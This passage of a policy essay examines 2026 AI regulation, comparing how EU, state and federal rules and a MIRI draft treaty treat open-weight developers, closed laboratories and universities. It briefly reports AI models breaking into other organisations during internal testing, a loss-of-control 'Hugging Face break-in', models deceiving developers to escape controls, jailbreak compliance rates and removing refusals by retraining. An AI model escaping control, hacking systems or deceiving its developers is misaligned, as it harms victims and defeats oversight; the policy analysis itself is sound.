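A steady fall from 55 to 33 per cent over five months, or 4.4 percentage points a month, would have brought the share to about 37 per cent in May and 33 per cent in June without any order. For the order to have caused the whole fall, the share would have had to stay at 55 per cent until 12 June and then average about 18 per cent for the remaining 18 days, assuming the June figure is an average for the month. That is hard to believe, especially as Anthropic's older models and all of Google's were still available.

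The restricted models were also too new to have accounted for much of the traffic. Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than a week, and GPT-5.6 had not been on sale at all. Any effect on usage must have come mostly from customers who feared other models might disappear too.

Closed models were also getting more expensive to use at the same time, and GLM-5.2 came out in June with results close to those of the leading closed models on several tests. The figure is only an approximate measure of closed models' share, because it leaves out xAI, whose main models are closed, and presumably includes OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss.

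A congressional report on Chinese open-weight models, reviewed by Uren (2026), gives a second figure. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, counted in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Both June restrictions had ended by then. The 60 per cent share could mean that customers had permanently lost trust, or that the restrictions had never mattered much. The figure covers only Americans and includes all open-weight models, so it cannot be compared with the earlier 33 per cent.

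Price probably influenced companies' choice of models more than fear of government restrictions did. According to the congressional report, American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, told the investigators that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said it could adapt open-weight models much more freely than closed ones. In Uren's account, none of the three mentions fear of government restrictions.

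Price also affects what a share of tokens means. Suppose that 60 of every 100 tokens go to open models and 40 to closed ones:

| Price of closed models, compared with open ones | Open models' share of spending |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 60 per cent |
| 5 times as high | 23 per cent |
| 10 times as high | 13 per cent |
| 30 times as high | 5 per cent |

Closed companies could still be earning most of the money while open models handle most of the text. People may also use cheap models for bulk work that they would not do at a higher price. But OpenRouter cannot track models that companies run on their own machines, so its figures understate the use of open models. Its customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A firm with a long contract for one closed model would react more slowly.

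Daily figures for each company would be a better test. If the order drove people to open models, the open share should have jumped after 12 June and perhaps fallen back after 30 June. If Anthropic's customers went to other closed companies, Google's or OpenAI's share should have jumped instead. A gradual change through the spring would suggest that people switched because of price and better open models. The published figures fit the gradual change best, but they cannot rule out a smaller effect from the order. A restriction lasting years would give customers far more reason to leave than one lasting 18 days.

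An open alternative might not always be available. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as strong as Mythos are dangerous, China will not want them to be open either.

### Who gains from which rule

In July 2026, nearly 150 companies signed a letter that opposed new restrictions on open-weight models and defended distillation as ordinary practice. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which sell closed models, according to *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a Hindustan Times editorial that broadly agrees with the letter.

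OpenAI's signature is weak evidence about how dangerous the company thinks open release is. The company had earlier accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an Axios report that, in the same month as the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Signing the letter and giving these warnings would be consistent if OpenAI wants freedom for American open models and limits on Chinese ones.

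Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban on open-weight models and, according to the editorial, calls unrestricted models a public good. He prefers controls on chip exports, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation. The editorial objects that these favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Chip controls do so most obviously, by holding back Chinese competitors. Rules against distillation protect whoever has the strongest model from being copied. Safety tests would bind Anthropic too, but a large company can more easily afford them than a small one.

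Some critics suspect that closed companies warn about safety to protect their business. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that these companies spend enormous sums but have few lasting advantages over cheaper competitors. He fears that governments will let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. Both accept that the companies are also genuinely concerned about safety.

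The timing is equally consistent with a company worrying only about safety. Kimi K3 appeared in the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in, and K3 itself completed AISI's simulated network attack, so such a company would have had good reason to speak up then. These companies have also taken positions that worked partly against their own interests. In Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It said this on the day the government blocked Anthropic's own product, though such a law would hurt a large company less than a small competitor.

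A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, and outsiders can check some claims better than others. AISI measured the hacking skills of open models, and the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 dangerous requests and found that it refused none of them. Neither organisation sells a competing model, so the concern about misuse of open models does not depend on what OpenAI or Anthropic says. Closed companies' claims about their own precautions deserve more scepticism, because outsiders have much less evidence about what happens inside those companies.

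The companies that argue for openness have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, and as the Hindustan Times editorial points out, many small AI developers would need them everywhere, while a few closed companies need them in only a few places. Nvidia would also lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei wants. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it little and hurt competitors that sell AI. Dawn reports that Meta has since stepped back from supporting open models. The change suggests that Meta's earlier arguments depended partly on its strategy, though it does not prove them wrong.

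American businesses that use Chinese models have an interest in keeping them cheap and legal. Members of Congress worry that the country will come to depend on these models. Their November report proposes a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. It would also give open developers lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren supports this but finds the report vague about what is dangerous in the Chinese models.

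If the programme worked, American open models would come closer to the best closed ones. The bureau had exempted open models in January 2025 largely because they were weaker, so the programme's success would undermine the government's best reason for the exemption.

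## Where laws and bills draw the line

The White House review exempts models whose developers publish the weights, but hardly any law or bill does the same. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois decide which developers to regulate based on computing power and money, so a company that publishes a very large model has the same duties as one that keeps it closed. The European Union relaxes some rules for open-source models, but not for the largest ones. The shared-methods argument is an objection to rules that apply only to closed companies, so it applies to few actual laws. It is still relevant to deciding whom to regulate, because it is compatible with restricting nobody, everybody, or a group defined by something other than openness.

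### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, it doesn't have to write the documentation, but the other two duties still apply.

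The Act's relief for open models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security, whether or not it publishes the weights. The European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in this category because of its abilities or number of users.

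Relieving open developers of paperwork but not of testing makes sense. Anyone can examine a published model, which partly replaces documentation. But a developer who skips testing may not know before publication whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

The size limit works less well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and Kimi K2.5 with less, although the two score almost the same on general ability. Unless the Commission intervenes, Kimi's developer can keep whatever relief its licence allows. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 probably allows none, because it excludes companies with more than 700 million users and an open-source licence has to be open to everyone.

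Some duties, such as watching for misuse, are nearly impossible to carry out once a model's weights are public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore encourages open developers to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

The Act also has two exclusions for research. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that posts weights for anyone to use, including businesses, may not meet the "solely" condition. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it applies to companies as much as to universities. Read literally, it covers much of the kind of internal testing in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations.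 Companies do have some duties before release, such as telling the Commission when they learn that a model will cross the compute threshold. But the second exclusion probably benefits large closed laboratories more than professors, because the laboratories do far more testing of models that they later sell.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish a short report when releasing it, tell the state about critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish and follow a plan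 for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

The law has no exemption for open models. Its definition of "deploy" includes letting other people modify or copy a model, which covers publishing the weights. The drafters adapted one duty to open release. A developer's plan has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights only, so a company does not have to plan how to protect weights it has already published.

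New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but exempts some universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law still excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It also excludes Empire AI, a research consortium. California has no equivalent exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

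New York's exemption does not cover all academic work. It leaves out universities in other states, even though the act applies to any frontier model used in New York. It also leaves out non-profit institutes such as the one that built OLMo.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies yearly independent third-party audits as the main difference from the other two laws. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* engrossed before the signing starts the audits in 2028 and has no exemption for open release or universities. But under that version, a developer that gives someone a model mainly for research on the model has not "deployed" it, so a closed company could share a model with a university without first publishing a report.

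One audit rule shows that legislators tend to have closed models in mind. It requires a large developer to keep its full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. OpenAI could start the five-year period by switching off a closed model, but nobody can say when deployment ends for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What the state laws count as danger

All three states define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definitions exclude risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This settles a dispute about marginal risk, because a company can argue that its model's answer is already in a textbook, but not that Kimi K3 would give the same answer. The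 baseline for marginal risk therefore does not rise with each open release.

The definitions of a safety incident fit the events of 2026 less well. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under another category, for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would have been just as unclear whether an open developer had to report a similar break-in by its model before release.

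### Bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a national version of these laws. The July text keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds a spending test to the revenue test. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also let a licensed outside organisation assess its precautions at least every six months.

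The bill's definitions and reporting duties make no exception for universities or open models. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. A company that sold a model as a service for six months and then released its weights would have to report again. This resembles the staged deployment that Casper and colleagues describe, though the bill requires a report rather than proof that the release is safe.

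The bill also drops the states' condition that a loss of control must injure someone, so the Hugging Face break-in would have counted if the models were above the compute threshold. The bill is laxer than the states on marginal risk, because it counts a model's help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a company might argue that anything a downloadable model provides is publicly available.

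Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been rewriting it. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a new version would override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The last requirement would cover activity inside a company, where secrecy is the main concern. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan's party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027.

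Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces to a framework the company published in June. Under that framework, the rules would bind a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The research budget test could cover a laboratory that has investors but no product. Such a laboratory may be the hardest kind for outsiders to observe, but it would not be "large" under the FRONTIER Act or the state laws, which all require revenue.

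Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if a federal judge agreed that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The summary mentions no exemption for open models, though an order blocking one would do little good after the model was published.

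In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that it would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe ones. It would apply to the most capable models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models, and all three keep them closed. But the reported criterion is ability, so the bill would also cover an open developer that caught up. The negotiators had not yet published a text, so the final wording could differ.

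A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The ban would therefore apply to everyone, although a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

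The bill's definition of superintelligence includes a system that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden abilities. A developer therefore could not defend an open-weight release by pointing to refusals that anyone can train away. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the bill would forbid acquiring or distributing such a system, so both publishing and downloading one could be offences. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Neither account mentions an exemption for universities or open developers.

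An older Senate bill is just as explicit about publication. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary on the bill-tracking site Legisletter.

### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's understanding. Under the treaty, the United States, China and other countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities.

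The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The hardware rule would not affect most academics, since the median conference paper on large models used four GPUs, but the research ban would, because four GPUs are enough to invent a more efficient training method.

MIRI includes research because a limit on compute weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example of a rival catching up, in four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the improvement. So MIRI accepts the premise that shared methods are dangerous, and concludes that governments should restrict closed companies, open developers and some academic work together.

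### Four developers under these rules

The differences are easier to see with four imaginary developers:

- A large closed laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It earns billions of dollars a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI.
- A second company has the same revenue, spending and compute, but publishes its weights under an open-source licence.
- A consortium of universities uses 10,000 H100 chips for about five months, reaches 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights.
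- A start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sells access to it.

| Rule | Closed laboratory | Company with open weights | University consortium | Closed start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | All duties, including risk tests | The same | The same, unless the model is solely for research | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary |
| California, New York | All duties | All duties | None | None |
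| Illinois | All duties and yearly audits | The same | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | All duties, audits and outside assessment | The same | None | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Senate draft | Covered if among the most capable | The same | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Permission needed, or a ban | The same | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
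| MIRI's draft treaty | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The first two developers get the same result under every rule. Openness would change the result only for the start-up in Europe, which could skip the documentation if it published its weights. The universities used too little compute to be covered by the American state laws, so New York's exemption makes no difference to them.

State rules on universities would start to matter if the consortium kept its chips running, because 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would pass 10²⁶ operations in between nine and ten months. Suppose the members were Cornell, Stanford and the University of Illinois. New York would exempt Cornell but not Stanford. California would probably treat Stanford as a "large" developer, because the law counts all of a developer's revenue, and a university with tuition fees, research grants and hospitals takes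 in far more than $500 million. The University of Illinois, which is public, could argue that the Illinois bill does not cover it, since the bill applies to a "person" and its list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Nobody has tested these readings in court.

The start-up could instead download a published frontier model, train away its refusals and sell the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. Retraining goes a little beyond that, but the New York and California definitions depend on how much compute the developer itself has used, and removing refusals takes very little. The original developer would have filed its report, but the start-up would not have to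 file one, even though the altered model might be the most dangerous version in circulation.

### Compute and money

A compute threshold is the easiest of these lines to apply. Developers know before training whether they will cross it, and auditors can verify this from the chips and electricity used. It exempts nearly all universities without naming them. It also regulates developers by scale, whether they are open or closed, as the shared-methods argument requires.

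Dangerous models may not stay large. With methods improving threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 5.8 × 10²⁴, Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5, in about two years and seven months. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a larger model or its outputs, could shorten that time. According to National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act at one stage also covered models made this way. The final text has no such clause. Biology is another gap, because a specialised model of proteins can be dangerous with far less compute, and the state laws apply only to general-purpose models anyway.

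A threshold should rise with the frontier if the danger comes from being ahead, with abilities that nobody has prepared for, but it should fall if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, that takes fewer resources to build over time. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to take better algorithms into account but allows them only to raise the number, even though better algorithms would most often be a reason to lower it. California will review its definitions every year and intends them to follow the frontier, but its legislators also wrote that smaller developers behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

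Revenue and spending thresholds keep legal and audit costs from using up a small company's budget, and they place the duties on the companies most able to pay. But money is a poor sign of danger, since a developer that gives away a dangerous model may earn little from it. In New York and under the Illinois bill, the main penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that crosses the compute threshold has duties but faces little risk if it ignores them. Anthropic's approach, in which meeting either the revenue or the spending threshold is enough, is better than requiring both.

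### Openness and universities

People who would exempt open developers can point to the benefits of published models. Outsiders study them, hospitals run them without sending data away, and Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help. An exemption also protects open developers from duties they cannot perform.

None of this is a reason for a company as rich as Meta to skip testing a model that it can never withdraw once published. The test happens once, so it would not have to slow research much. Open developers also differ in how careful they are. A 2025 evaluation by CAISI, cited by the Manhattan Institute, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. In the same evaluation, agents built on OpenAI's open-weight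 gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any built on DeepSeek's models. A blanket exemption gives open developers no legal reason to be more careful before release.

The Manhattan Institute proposes another incentive for openness. Large laboratories want permission under antitrust law to cooperate against theft and distillation. They would get it if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. This would keep the benefits that supporters of an exemption want while still requiring models to be evaluated. Özcan and colleagues would likewise allow freer release of models that are shown to be safe. Both proposals need an evaluator who can tell in advance whether a model is safe to publish, and controlled tests can seldom show that.

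An exemption for universities is easier to defend at present. It gives up almost no oversight, because no university trains models with anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. Without it, the threat of paperwork might discourage the people who study AI's faults. But its small effect is also a reason to think it unnecessary. It would matter only once a university had built a very large model, which is when a government would most want a report on it. New York's version at least covers only academic research, so a university could not easily use it to shelter a commercial product.

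### Ability and publication

A rule based on what a model can do targets the danger directly. It would cover a distilled model, a cheap one and a university's virus model, but not a huge, harmless one. But nobody knows what a model can do until after training, and testers can miss an ability even then. Such a rule also needs precise wording. Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor might claim that some chatbots already on sale fit that description. Developers facing possible prison sentences would need to know much more exactly what the law forbids. Lawmakers can use a compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, then use the results to decide what happens next. The state laws already take a weak version of this approach by requiring large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

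Rules on publishing methods follow most directly from the shared-methods argument, because they restrict the methods themselves. MIRI's treaty is at least consistent on this point.

Such a restriction would have serious drawbacks. Officials would have to identify dangerous papers in advance, even though the value of some methods becomes clear only at large scale. In the earlier example, withholding new methods delayed a fast-growing rival by five months at most but shut out a university altogether. The restriction could also stop work that makes AI safer, because a better understanding of how models learn helps people both control and improve them.

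In the United States, such a rule would also have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the precedent is weak. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech, as code might. Scientific papers plainly are speech, so a ban on publishing methods would be harder to defend in court than a rule on releasing weights.
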